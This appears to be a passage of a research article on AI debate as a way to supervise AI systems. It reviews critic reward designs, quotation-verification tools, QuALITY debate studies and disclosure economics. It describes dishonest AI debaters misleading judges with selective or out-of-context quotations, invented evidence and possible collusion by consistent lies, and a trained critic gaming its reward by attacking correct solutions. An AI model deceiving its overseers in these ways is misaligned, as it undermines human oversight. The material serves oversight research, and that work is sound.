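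The update added three pairings on mathematics and reported gains for debate over consultancy in two of them. One of these gains is doubtful. With the gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution without any speeches. The consultant's defence had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about what it was without speeches.

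Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 study of human debaters, objected in a comment on the update that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts evenly, which could make debate look better than it is. Elasky replied that ordinary accuracy had also risen, by 8 to 11 points in the three original successes. Michael's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that if nobody has a reason to attack a correct solution, the method is closer to an elaborate grader than to an adversarial debate, and the adversarial case is the one that matters for supervising an AI that may be trying to deceive.

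### A critic rewarded for attacking

In Google DeepMind's training study, telling the critic to be an "Honest Broker" did not keep it honest, because conceding earned no reward. Under the alternative "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, the critic was told to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution. If it found no error, it was to point the judge to the part that most needed checking, without suggesting that the solution was correct, since it might have missed something.

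Kenton and colleagues found that, with both prompts, the trained critic attacked almost everything, sometimes over trivial ambiguities such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A spurious doubt earned the critic 0.125 points even if it won only one of the judge's eight votes.

The judge's instructions partly allowed for this with a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. A judge who knows this may be more likely to discount a weak attack than one who believes the critic is impartial.

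Training therefore leaves a critic free to agree only if agreeing can score better than disagreeing. When the proposer and critic disagree, Elasky and colleagues plan to reward the winner and penalise the loser. When they agree, neither gains or loses points unless both are wrong, in which case both lose points. If the reward and penalty are equal, the critic should attack a solution it believes is correct only if it has a better than even chance of fooling the judge.

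They have not reported results from training with these rewards. Without reference answers, the judge also has to notice when both debaters are wrong, and a judge who simply accepts what they agree on will seldom notice. In 2018, Irving and colleagues rejected the similar idea of rewarding both debaters for honesty, because the debaters could collude by telling consistent lies. In Google DeepMind's preliminary experiments, allowing draws produced results no better than having no critic.

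### When both debaters hold the same wrong answer

Copies of one model tend to share mistakes. Suppose both debaters in the hospital case believe that the triage rule shortened waits, when it did not. The manager then hears something different under each design:

| Design | What the manager hears |
|---|---|
| Assigned positions | One debater has to argue for "no" |
| Both choose and precommit | Both say "yes" |
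| Open debate | The protagonist says "yes", and the antagonist has to argue for "no" |
| Proposer and a critic free to agree | The proposer says "yes", and the critic endorses it |
| Proposer and a critic rewarded for attacking | The proposer says "yes", and the critic looks for a flaw |

A debater that has to argue for "no" may find last summer's figure while searching for something to say, even if it expects to lose. Its case will probably be weaker than one made with conviction, but the manager at least learns that a case exists. With more than two possible answers, the antagonist's assigned answer could be wrong too. A critic rewarded for attacking "yes" can show that it is wrong without knowing the right answer.

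A critic that is free to agree does the most harm here, because its agreement looks like independent confirmation. A zero-sum reward helps if the debaters are only pretending to believe "yes", since either could win by arguing for "no", but it can't help with a mistake that neither has noticed.

### Choosing between the designs

Assigned positions suit a question that comes with two answers to compare. If the hospital manager has two reports with opposite answers, both should get a full defence, whichever answer the models would choose themselves. Assigned positions also suit experiments on whether a set of rules favours the truth, provided the debater assigned the false answer argues competently. If debate beats assigned consultancy in such an experiment, that doesn't prove debate improves on ordinary training.

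A model that is learning to answer questions should choose its own answers, because people will use those answers. Earlier training experiments that Kenton and colleagues cite assigned debaters the wrong answer half the time, so much of the training went into defending false answers. When the proposer chooses its own answer, the evidence so far favours a critic that is rewarded for attacking, with a strict length limit and, if the judge is weak, a closing rebuttal. A critic that may agree is better suited to checking a finished answer once, when nobody will train on the verdict and the critic gains nothing from a false alarm.

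## Quotation tools and hidden-passage debates

A judge who can't tell real evidence from invented evidence may side with the wrong debater, whoever chose the answers. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 image experiment, the debaters couldn't invent evidence because they could only choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show the judge, not alter them.

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The judge was a small classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. With six pixels and no debaters to choose them, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest player each named a digit and then chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

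Part of this gain came from precommitment, which left the judge with two possibilities instead of ten. Without precommitment, the honest player's win rate still exceeded the classifier's unaided accuracy by 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 points with four, even though the other player was trying to mislead the judge.

Irving and colleagues were testing debate as a way to answer questions with too much evidence for a judge to take in, such as whether a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports a theory about the early universe. Debaters would show the judge small parts of the photograph, which works only if they can't fake those parts. Debating whether a coin landed heads, for example, is pointless if nobody shows the judge the coin. The pixels in the experiment were already verified evidence, although there was no separate checking step, because the judge could be sure that they were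 genuine. They were not guaranteed to be representative of the whole digit.

### Questions about stories the judge can't read

In a hidden-passage debate, the debaters read a text and argue over a question about it. The judge sees only the question, the possible answers and whatever the debaters write or quote. The debaters' access to the text stands in for the greater knowledge of a future AI system.

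The main source of questions is QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a reading-comprehension dataset that Richard Pang and colleagues published in 2022. Crowd workers read a whole text and wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. Other workers answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with 45 seconds to skim the text. A question counts as hard if the workers with unlimited time got it right but most of those who skimmed got it wrong. Workers also marked the most tempting wrong answer.

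Debate researchers usually keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, so a random guess is right half the time. Michael et al. and Khan et al. used science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words from Project Gutenberg. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge rarely helps answer the questions. In 91% of Michael et al.'s debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

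A long story also gives both sides plenty to quote. Khan and colleagues had found that on other datasets, where wrong answers were hard to defend persuasively, models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend one. However, a human judge can use each story only once, because a debate reveals part of the plot. After filtering for hard, unambiguous questions, Khan and colleagues had 200 questions left for human judges.

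### How the software checks a quotation

The judge can't look up a quotation in a hidden story, so software does it. In the version by Khan and colleagues, the steps are:

1. The debater puts special markers around the words it is quoting.
2. The software strips punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, then searches the story for the same words in the same order.
3. If it finds them, it tags the quotation as verified. Otherwise it tags it as unverified.
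4. The judge reads the tagged transcript, with instructions to trust only verified quotations. The debaters also see the tags in later rounds.

Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

Suppose the hospital manager had such a tool, and the hospital's note on last summer's figure contained the line "Does it leave anything out? No, waits over four hours count." The tool would treat possible quotations like this:

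| Marked as a quotation | Tag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No, waits over four hours count | Verified | The words match |
| waits over four hours count | Verified | Part of a sentence can match too |
| No waits over four hours count | Verified | The software ignores the missing comma, which reverses the meaning |
| Waits longer than four hours count | Unverified | The paraphrase is fair, but the words differ |
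| We ignore waits over four hours | Unverified | The debater invented it |

The software marks both fair paraphrases and inventions as "unverified", so the tag doesn't prove that a debater lied. Anthropic's fairly strict matching in 2023 also marked harmless copying errors as unverified. The software doesn't check quotations that a debater puts in ordinary quotation marks instead of the special markers. Khan and colleagues told judges to treat such quotations as unverified.

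A verified tag means only that the words appear in the text. They may come from a character who is lying, the next sentence may contradict them, or they may have little to do with the question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives an example in which two debaters disagree about why a family is travelling through space. One says the family are missionaries who want to colonise planets, and quotes a woman who looks forward to having many babies and "a good-sized community". The other says the family want to make money, and quotes a grandfather boasting about his hundred million dollars. Matching these quotes to the text would show that the characters said them, but not why the family set out.

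### Four studies from 2023 and 2024

These studies all used QuALITY and some form of quotation check:

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, trained | Claude 2, trained | 67% | – | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
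| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | – | 68% | 77% |

The studies used different questions, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Anthropic, for instance, chose questions at random rather than selecting hard ones, which may be why its judge did so well without reading any arguments.

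### People as debaters

Michael and colleagues wanted the strongest debaters they could find. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters wrote opening statements simultaneously and then took turns. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. A consultant had twice the limits for text and quotations, so the judge could see as much of the story per round as in a debate.

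Judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in the 154 human debates and 5.8% in the 96 human consultancies, yet they were more accurate in the debates. A consultant defending a wrong answer can quote at length and leave out the passage that matters. Judges failed to get the key evidence from the consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that passage. Michael and colleagues suggest that this incentive also makes unquoted claims more believable, since an opponent who could refute them would have done so.

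Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added consultancy partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed. Adjusting for differences between judges left the result barely significant (p = 0.049).

GPT-4 made poor use of the quotation tool. In each round of a debate, the two copies together quoted about 127 characters that the judge hadn't already seen, compared with 362 for the human debaters. About 35% of what they quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4 was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 60% when a person did. Debate may therefore have shown no advantage with GPT-4 more because the model was weak at debating and deceiving than because of any fault in the rules.

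### Training the judge as well as the debaters

In Anthropic's 2023 update, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes training a version of Claude 2 to debate. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Debaters could quote as much as they liked. Training rewarded the argument for the answer the judge preferred and penalized the other argument, and both the reward and the penalty were larger when the judge's preference was stronger. At the same time, the researchers trained the judge on 1,586 questions to pick the correct answer.

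On 500 other questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 77.7% after 50 steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions, so the debate judge had learned something about evaluating arguments and not just about the questions. Both debate figures average over all the debaters, strong and weak, so the rise reflects the judge's training. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether having an opposing debater helped.

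The amount of quotation stayed roughly constant throughout training, although the debaters could have won by quoting more and more of the story. The researchers had been ready to penalise this.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and another copy, which couldn't read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The consultants used the same method. The main test used 47 questions and 21 human judges, who gave 953 verdicts.

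Debate beat consultancy by 22 percentage points with a model as judge and by 10 with human judges. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so debate closed most of the gap between judging without the text and judging with it. The comparison with unaided people is less direct because it relies on a separate set of 24 questions. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not improve their accuracy.

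In a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters, models were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. Judges were therefore more accurate with stronger debaters. They were less accurate with stronger consultants, because selecting for persuasion helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. This is some of the best evidence that lies are harder to defend than to refute, but the software in this setting could expose invented quotations.

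The tool does not help a debater find the right passage. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line that would have proved its answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem in 46% of the mistaken verdicts in human debates. Poor choices matter because judges rely heavily on quotations. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide.

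### Taking the quotations away

Khan and colleagues measured how much the quotation tool contributed by comparing debates in which debaters could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge. The judge was less accurate without quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The same happened in consultancy.

The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, so in this setting adding arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues still used both in their main experiments because arguments and quotations together are more natural for human readers. The test did not include human judges, who might struggle to see how six quotations alone from a story they had not read bear on the question.

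The 76% and 88% figures therefore measure debate combined with a trusted source of evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation tool, a dishonest debater could make up another version of the story and the judge would have no way to find out. They expect any useful form of debate to need something similar, such as quotations from trusted sources or experimental data.

### Judges who ignored the tags

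A tag helps only if the judge uses it, and the first model judges did not. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by changing only the tags in the transcripts. In some transcripts they marked all of one debater's verified quotations as unverified, and in others they removed the tags. With the original instructions, the judge was about equally accurate in every case, so it was trusting any text that looked like a quotation, and a debater could have invented quotations without being penalised.

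The researchers then explained the tags more explicitly and told the judge to consider, before deciding, whether verified quotations supported each argument. After this, the judge used the tags, and its accuracy was high when the researchers relabelled the dishonest debater's quotations as unverified and low when they relabelled the honest debater's.

The second result also shows a drawback of the fix, which is that a judge who distrusts unverified quotations will also distrust an honest debater who copies a line carelessly. Strong debaters seldom have this problem. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were verified, while weaker models invented more of theirs. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge chose wrongly and traced none of the mistakes to unverified quotations by the honest debater.

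### Training debaters to win

Arnesen and colleagues trained a much smaller debater, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. It first learned to imitate debates from the earlier studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. It then debated copies of itself over two rounds, with both sides speaking simultaneously in each. At each turn, one debater wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that debater's answer.

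The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained to match human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. This tendency to agree would have made consultancy too easy to beat.

As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy on 433 new questions rose by four percentage points. The researchers never rewarded the debaters for being right, and the judge did not change during this stage, so the gain came from what the debaters wrote. The gain was small, but Anthropic had not found one. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no clear improvement.

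Arnesen and colleagues also separated some of the possible reasons for debate's lead over consultancy:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Giving the judge a case for both answers accounts for seven of the nine points. Rebuttals can't explain all of the other two, because the debaters, unlike the consultants, had also trained against an opponent. Judges were as accurate with one round, in which nobody can reply, as with two. One-round debates look just like two consultants' cases side by side, yet the debate-trained models still led to better verdicts in them for most of the second half of training. Competition seems to have helped mainly by changing what the debaters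 learned to write.

By the end of training, debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. Consultants quoted about 70% less, although the results varied so much that this decline was barely significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from their first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so having an opponent gives a debater a reason to find evidence. The debaters' methods also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against, while the consultants' methods transferred less well.

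### Repeating the experiments with current models

All four studies used models from 2023 and 2024, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Current models should copy text more reliably and find better passages, which would correct the honest debaters' most common fault. They should also be better at building a false case from a long story. The older results can't show which change would matter more.

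Several of the main debate experiments of 2026 used mathematics, programming problems or puzzles instead of hidden stories. Guan and Hou used questions about long passages, but their debaters were too weak to show what current models would do.

Anyone repeating the QuALITY experiments with a current model as judge would first have to check that the judge can't answer the questions from memory. The Gutenberg stories used as hidden passages are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPT-4 had probably been trained on them. Khan and colleagues tested their judge by having it answer without arguments, and its score of 48% was no better than guessing. If a newer model scored well above 50% on the same test, the experiment would need stories written after that model's training ended.

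## Misleading arguments built from true quotations

A debater who can only use genuine quotations can still mislead the judge by choosing which words to quote and where to stop. The following made-up story offers several ways to do it:

> By morning every seedling in the greenhouse was white. "Frost," Tobin told the council. "I felt it in my bones." Mara said nothing. She had wiped a leaf with her thumb, and the white had come off as salt. Only the ferryman carried salt, and he had pulled her out of the river when she was nine. The council turned to her. "It was a cold night," she said, which was true, and they voted to buy a stove.

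Suppose a judge who can't read the story has to decide whether frost or salt killed the seedlings. The correct answer is salt, but quotation software would verify all of these:

| Quotation offered for frost | How it misleads |
|---|---|
| "the white had come off" | Missing context: the next two words are "as salt" |
| "I felt it in my bones" | A character's false belief: Tobin means it, but he is wrong |
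| "Frost", "I felt it in my bones" and "It was a cold night" | An unrepresentative sample: everything the characters say aloud points to frost, and only the narration mentions salt |
| "They voted to buy a stove" | No bearing on the question: it shows what the council believed, not what happened |

Debaters can also wrongly dismiss a true statement as a character's lie. Michael and colleagues published a debate about the story "Cosmic Yo-Yo" in which the honest debater quoted a character who says that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The opponent replied that the character had a motive to lie. The judge asked for evidence of this, got none, and chose the correct answer.

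A true but irrelevant quotation did more damage in a debate about the title of "Jupiter's Joke". The honest debater misremembered where some stolen emeralds were, and the opponent quoted a line placing them on Mars. Their location had little to do with the title, but the judge ruled against the honest debater mainly for telling "a flat-out lie". Barnes and Christiano's meta-debate question would let an honest debater accept such a quotation and argue about whether it matters.

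### Two debates about the seedlings

Suppose each debater may quote at most ten words of the greenhouse story per debate but can otherwise write freely. In a debate about what killed the seedlings, the opponent says that Mara rubbed a leaf and "the white had come off", as frost does under a warm thumb. The honest debater restores the missing context by quoting two more words, "the white had come off as salt". This quotation uses only seven words, and the opponent has no good reply to it.

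A second debate asks why Mara didn't tell the council about the salt. The correct answer is that she was protecting the ferryman, who had saved her life. The opponent argues that the council frightened her, quoting "The council turned to her" and "Mara said nothing". To show her real reason, the honest debater needs three pieces of text:

- "had come off as salt"
- "Only the ferryman carried salt"
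- "the ferryman had pulled her out of the river"

That is 19 words. The honest debater quotes the first two pieces, which use up the allowance, and describes the rescue without quoting it. The opponent replies that nothing in the story gives Mara a reason to protect the ferryman, and the judge can't tell who is right. Leaving out a different piece wouldn't help, since the opponent could deny that one instead. Another turn with ten more words would let the debater quote the rescue.

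### Claims that something never happens

One quotation would refute the opponent's false claim that nothing gives Mara a reason. If the claim had been true, no single quotation could have proved it, so the judge would have had to read the whole story or rely on the other debater to quote any counterexample.

The absence of a counterexample tells the judge more when the other debater is better at searching for one. Suppose the judge gives a "never" claim a 50% chance of being true, and the other debater would find and quote any counterexample 90% of the time. If none appears, the probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. If the other debater would find a counterexample only half the time, it rises to 67%. In consultancy, nobody has a reason to produce a counterexample, so the probability stays at 50%.

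One human consultancy was about the highest authority any woman holds in a story. The consultant correctly answered "servant" and offered to paste in the whole text to show that no woman was a farmer, but then realised it was 6,500 words long, not 6,500 characters. The judge chose the right answer but noted that the consultant could have left out key evidence.

A judge could instead check parts of the text at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser checking a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and violates at least one, testing one at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/J.

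This works poorly for finding a single line in a long story. The stories Michael and colleagues used averaged 27,700 characters, or 56 pieces of up to 500 characters each. If only one piece contains the counterexample, the judge has to read 54 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. A debater who has read the story can go straight to the right line.

### How much to discount selected evidence

Suppose each relevant passage in a text points to either "yes" or "no". Each passage has a 60% chance of pointing to "yes" if the correct answer is "yes", and a 40% chance if it is "no". The judge initially thinks "yes" has a 50% chance of being correct, and a debater quotes three passages that point to "yes".

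A judge who treats these three passages as a random sample multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each passage. Even odds become 3.375 to 1, a 77% probability of "yes".

But if the debater had ten passages to choose from and room for three, it could do this whenever at least three of the ten pointed to "yes". The chance of that is 98.8% if the answer is "yes" and 83.3% if it is "no". The odds should therefore rise only to 0.988/0.833, or 1.19 to 1.

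| Passages the debater could choose from | Probability of "yes" after three favourable quotations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 77% |
| 10 | 54% |
| 50 | 50% |

Suppose the debater, who has ten passages and can quote up to three, quotes only two. A judge who expects selective quoting should conclude that the other eight point to "no" and lower the probability of "yes" to 8%. A judge who ignores selective quoting would raise it to 69%.

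If the opponent quotes three "no" passages, even a judge who ignores selection returns to an estimate of 50%. This prevents a mistake but leaves the judge no better informed. Giving both sides equal space can also distort the evidence. In an example from *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a fifth of the observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while the other wants a low one and shows only 4s. If both show the same number of observations, the average of what the judge sees is 6.5.

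Cao and Sun suggest giving every observation its own slot, which stays empty if the advocate withholds that observation. If each advocate controls 50 observations, one typically shows ten 9s and the other shows forty 4s, so the displayed values average 5. A quotation allowance in a debate lacks this safeguard, because a debater can use all of it on a few unusual passages. Fixed slots require someone to list the relevant evidence in advance, which is practical for registered medical studies but much harder for a story.

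People discount selected evidence, but not enough. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which a sender saw several true but imprecise signals about a hidden value and could show a receiver only one or three of them. The sender wanted the receiver to guess high. Receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more signals to choose from, but their guesses were still too high in every version of the experiment.

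Most senders showed their best signals, but a minority held back high ones when the true value was low. A model trained to win might show them anyway. Farina and colleagues also found that forcing senders to fill every slot would do little when they had many signals, since they already filled the slots with favourable ones. The experiment had no opposing sender, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate.

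### When silence reveals the truth

Under some conditions, selective disclosure hides nothing. Economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives the classic "unravelling" argument. Suppose a seller's product has a quality from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. The buyer pays according to the quality they expect.

If the buyer assumes that a silent seller has average quality, 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by proving their quality. The remaining silent sellers average 2, so a seller with a 3 also gains by proving it. The average then falls to 1.5, and a seller with a 2 gains by doing the same. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain, so the buyer can infer that a silent seller has a 1. As *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) explains, sellers always want to separate themselves from those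 with lower quality.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition among interested parties brings out the truth. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for one who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less knowledge and sophistication.

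In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of this work, full disclosure requires that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A debate between a correct and an incorrect answer meets this condition because the honest debater wants the judge to know the truth. The other assumptions fit debate less well.

One condition for unravelling is that the decision maker knows what evidence is available. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling works when the sender can prove any true claim, and contrasts this with cases in which the sender can't prove a lack of evidence. A debate judge knows that both debaters have the whole story, but not how many of its passages matter. An honest debater also can't prove with a quotation that no contrary passage exists.

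Disclosure must also use few of a debater's resources, but every quotation in a debate uses up part of a limited allowance. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Cao and Sun, 2026) shows that when disclosure is costly, one sender discloses less if another discloses more. Adding an opponent may therefore reduce what each side reveals. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, two human debaters together revealed 362 new characters of the story per round, compared with 402 for a single human consultant. The researchers suggest another explanation, that consultants need more evidence because judges don't trust them.

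Finally, the judge has to be sceptical and respond to small changes in the evidence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers who have only a few actions. If the buyer in the quality example can only accept or refuse a fixed price, and accepts whenever the expected quality is at least 3, every seller can stay silent and still make a sale. A judge who only names a winner gives debaters a similar reason to stop presenting evidence once they expect to win. Michael and colleagues avoided this by asking judges for probabilities and scoring each debater on the logarithm of the probability given to its answer, so more convincing evidence always improved a debater's score.

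### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read the human debates and consultancies that judges got wrong and labelled each wrong verdict with one or more causes.

| Cause | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| The honest side didn't present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
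| The judge decided after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The debaters didn't respond to each other | 0% | 21% |
| The honest side said something false and the judge found out | 4% | 8% |

Each format had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so 46% is about 11 debates. Even so, the main evidence problem seems to shift from consultants hiding a passage to honest debaters overlooking one.

Michael and colleagues show the difference with a spy story called "The Cool War". The spy, Pashkov, sells weapons to two Cuban agents, steals an invoice from them and plants it in a stolen car to frame them. The question is why he sold them the weapons. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov's own words during the sale appear to support the wrong answer: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

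In the human debate, the opponent quoted that line, the honest debater quoted the passage about the planting of the invoice, and the judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer. In the human consultancy, the consultant kept returning to the same line over 11 speeches and never mentioned the planting, even when the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side. The judge finished 60% sure of the wrong answer, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

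When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question, both quoted the line about a disturbance, each for a different answer. One used it in all seven of its speeches. The judge chose the correct answer with only 65% confidence and called the debate circular. A genuine quotation that fits both answers does little to support either. Across the experiment, judges rated GPT-4's evidence 2.2 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Participants also learned to watch for AI debaters whose quotations were unrelated to their arguments. Irrelevant quotations were a useful warning sign in 2023, but a more capable model would probably choose quotations that fit its case.

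### Restoring the missing context

Software could automatically show the judge the text around each quotation. The transcripts give some idea of when this would help, because they record each quotation's position in the story, counted in words and punctuation marks.

In a debate about "Stalemate in Space", the opponent quoted a line saying that a man never took his telepathic probe from a woman's mind, but the text three positions later reads "it was not too difficult to elude the probe". After the honest debater quoted this and other missing context, the judge's probability for the correct answer rose from 35% to 75%. The honest debater still lost because the opponent exposed a lie the honest debater had told about the plot.

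The missing text was also close to the quotation in a consultancy about "Muck Man", a story in which people called changelings have their bodies altered for life on other planets. The consultant argued that the main benefit was superhuman powers, but the correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The consultant quoted "advantages of changeling bodies were greater", but the words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling" appear eight positions later.

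Showing 30 words on either side of each quotation would have revealed both omissions. It wouldn't have helped in "The Cool War", where Pashkov plants the invoice almost 1,700 positions after the misleading line. It would also add as many as 360 words to a debate with six quotations. The researchers selected these three transcripts as interesting cases, so the sample doesn't show how often the missing context is nearby.

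Debaters could instead be allowed to extend each other's quotations without using their own allowance. In the debate about what killed the seedlings, the honest debater would add only "as salt", and the judge would read extra text only where a debater thought it mattered. The extensions would need a limit, or an opponent could surround a good quotation with irrelevant text. This rule wouldn't help either when the relevant passage is far from the quotation, or in consultancy, where there is no opponent to extend it.

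Another remedy is to let judges request passages. In the "Muck Man" consultancy, the judge repeatedly asked for the text after the misleading quotation. The consultant first supplied the words on either side of the crucial clause but omitted the clause itself. After demanding and receiving the full text, the judge raised the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 90%. Michael and colleagues call this success atypical. In the "Cool War" consultancy, the judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, and neither passage helped.

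An opponent can show the judge where to look. In the "Cool War" debate, the judge had read two accounts of the sale and asked the opponent for the full scene. The opponent had room to quote only part of it, but that part showed Pashkov pocketing the invoice, which supported the honest debater's account. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, letting human judges question AI debaters didn't improve accuracy, so requests may help only when the judge knows what to ask for.

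It would be safer for software to answer these requests than for a debater to. Participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues noted that a dishonest consultant could say that the text contained no evidence for the other answer. Software can return every line a judge asks for, though it can't decide which passages are relevant.

Michael and colleagues also suggest requiring judges to continue for at least one more round after the first round and after any change in the answer they favour. The debaters made their opening statements simultaneously, so a judge who stopped after one round gave the honest debater no chance to correct a misleading quotation.

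## Code execution, retrieval and formal proof as evidence

Besides checking the wording of a quotation, software can run a program, search a collection of documents or check a mathematical proof. A judge who couldn't do these things unaided can rely on the result, but each result settles a narrower point than the one the debaters are arguing about.

| Check | What a debater submits | What the machine establishes | What the judge still has to decide |
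|---|---|---|---|
| Running a program once | A program and an input | The output for that input | Whether the task allows the input, and whether the output is wrong |
| Running a set of tests | A program | Which of these tests it passes | Whether the tests fit the task and cover enough cases |
| Retrieval | A query or a citation | That a source contains certain text | Whether the source is right and bears on the question |
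| Proof checking | A formal statement and its proof | That the statement follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether the statement expresses the original question |
| Simulation | A model and its settings | What the model predicts with those settings | Whether the model and settings are good enough |

### A debate over a faulty program

Suppose the hospital manager asks an AI system for a program that calculates the average wait on a given day. Under the specification, each line of the input file covers one patient "treated that day" and gives the patient's arrival and treatment times on a 24-hour clock. The proposer's program converts both times to minutes after midnight, subtracts arrival from treatment and averages the results.

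The critic gives the one-line input "23:50 00:20" and claims that the program prints −1,410 when the answer should be 30. If nobody can run the program, the proposer can falsely reply that it adds a day whenever the result is negative, and the manager would have to read the code to check.

Software runs the program on the critic's input and shows the manager the output, a wait of −1,410. The proposer can't dispute the number or defend a negative wait. It can only reply that the specification doesn't allow this input, because the file covers one day and the patient arrived the day before.

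The manager now has to read one sentence, which says the file lists patients "treated that day". This patient therefore belongs in the file, and the critic wins. If the wording had been "arrived and treated that day", the critic's input would have proved nothing. If it had been "that day's patients", the manager would have had to decide what the program was for, a question no software could settle but a hospital manager probably could.

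Two of Elasky and colleagues' transcripts show what can go wrong when the judge can't run the code. In one, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero, but predicted the wrong output. The program printed 4 instead of the correct 1, while the critic thought it would print 0. The judge thought a special case in the code made it print 1, though there was no such case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In the other, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot to update a variable and reported a failure. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Running each program once would have exposed these mistakes.

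The hospital example is easy partly because a negative wait is plainly wrong. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test for counterexamples. A script checks that the input meets the problem's constraints, and the program's output must differ from that of a known correct solution. Real oversight usually has no known correct solution, and debate would hardly be necessary if it did. The critic therefore has to argue for the expected output or find an input that produces an output any reader can see is wrong.

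Deciding whether an input is valid can also be difficult. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to look for errors in the scripts that check inputs, both invalid inputs they accepted and unusual but valid ones they rejected. People had to repair the scripts by hand in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. For example, an input might be valid only if a network has a route that visits every point exactly once, which can be very hard to determine.

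### Passing and failing tests

A single failing input refutes the claim that a program is correct, even if the critic tried many others first and reports only the one that failed. But selective evidence can mislead when the proposer shows ten inputs that work, because the proposer may have left out one that fails.

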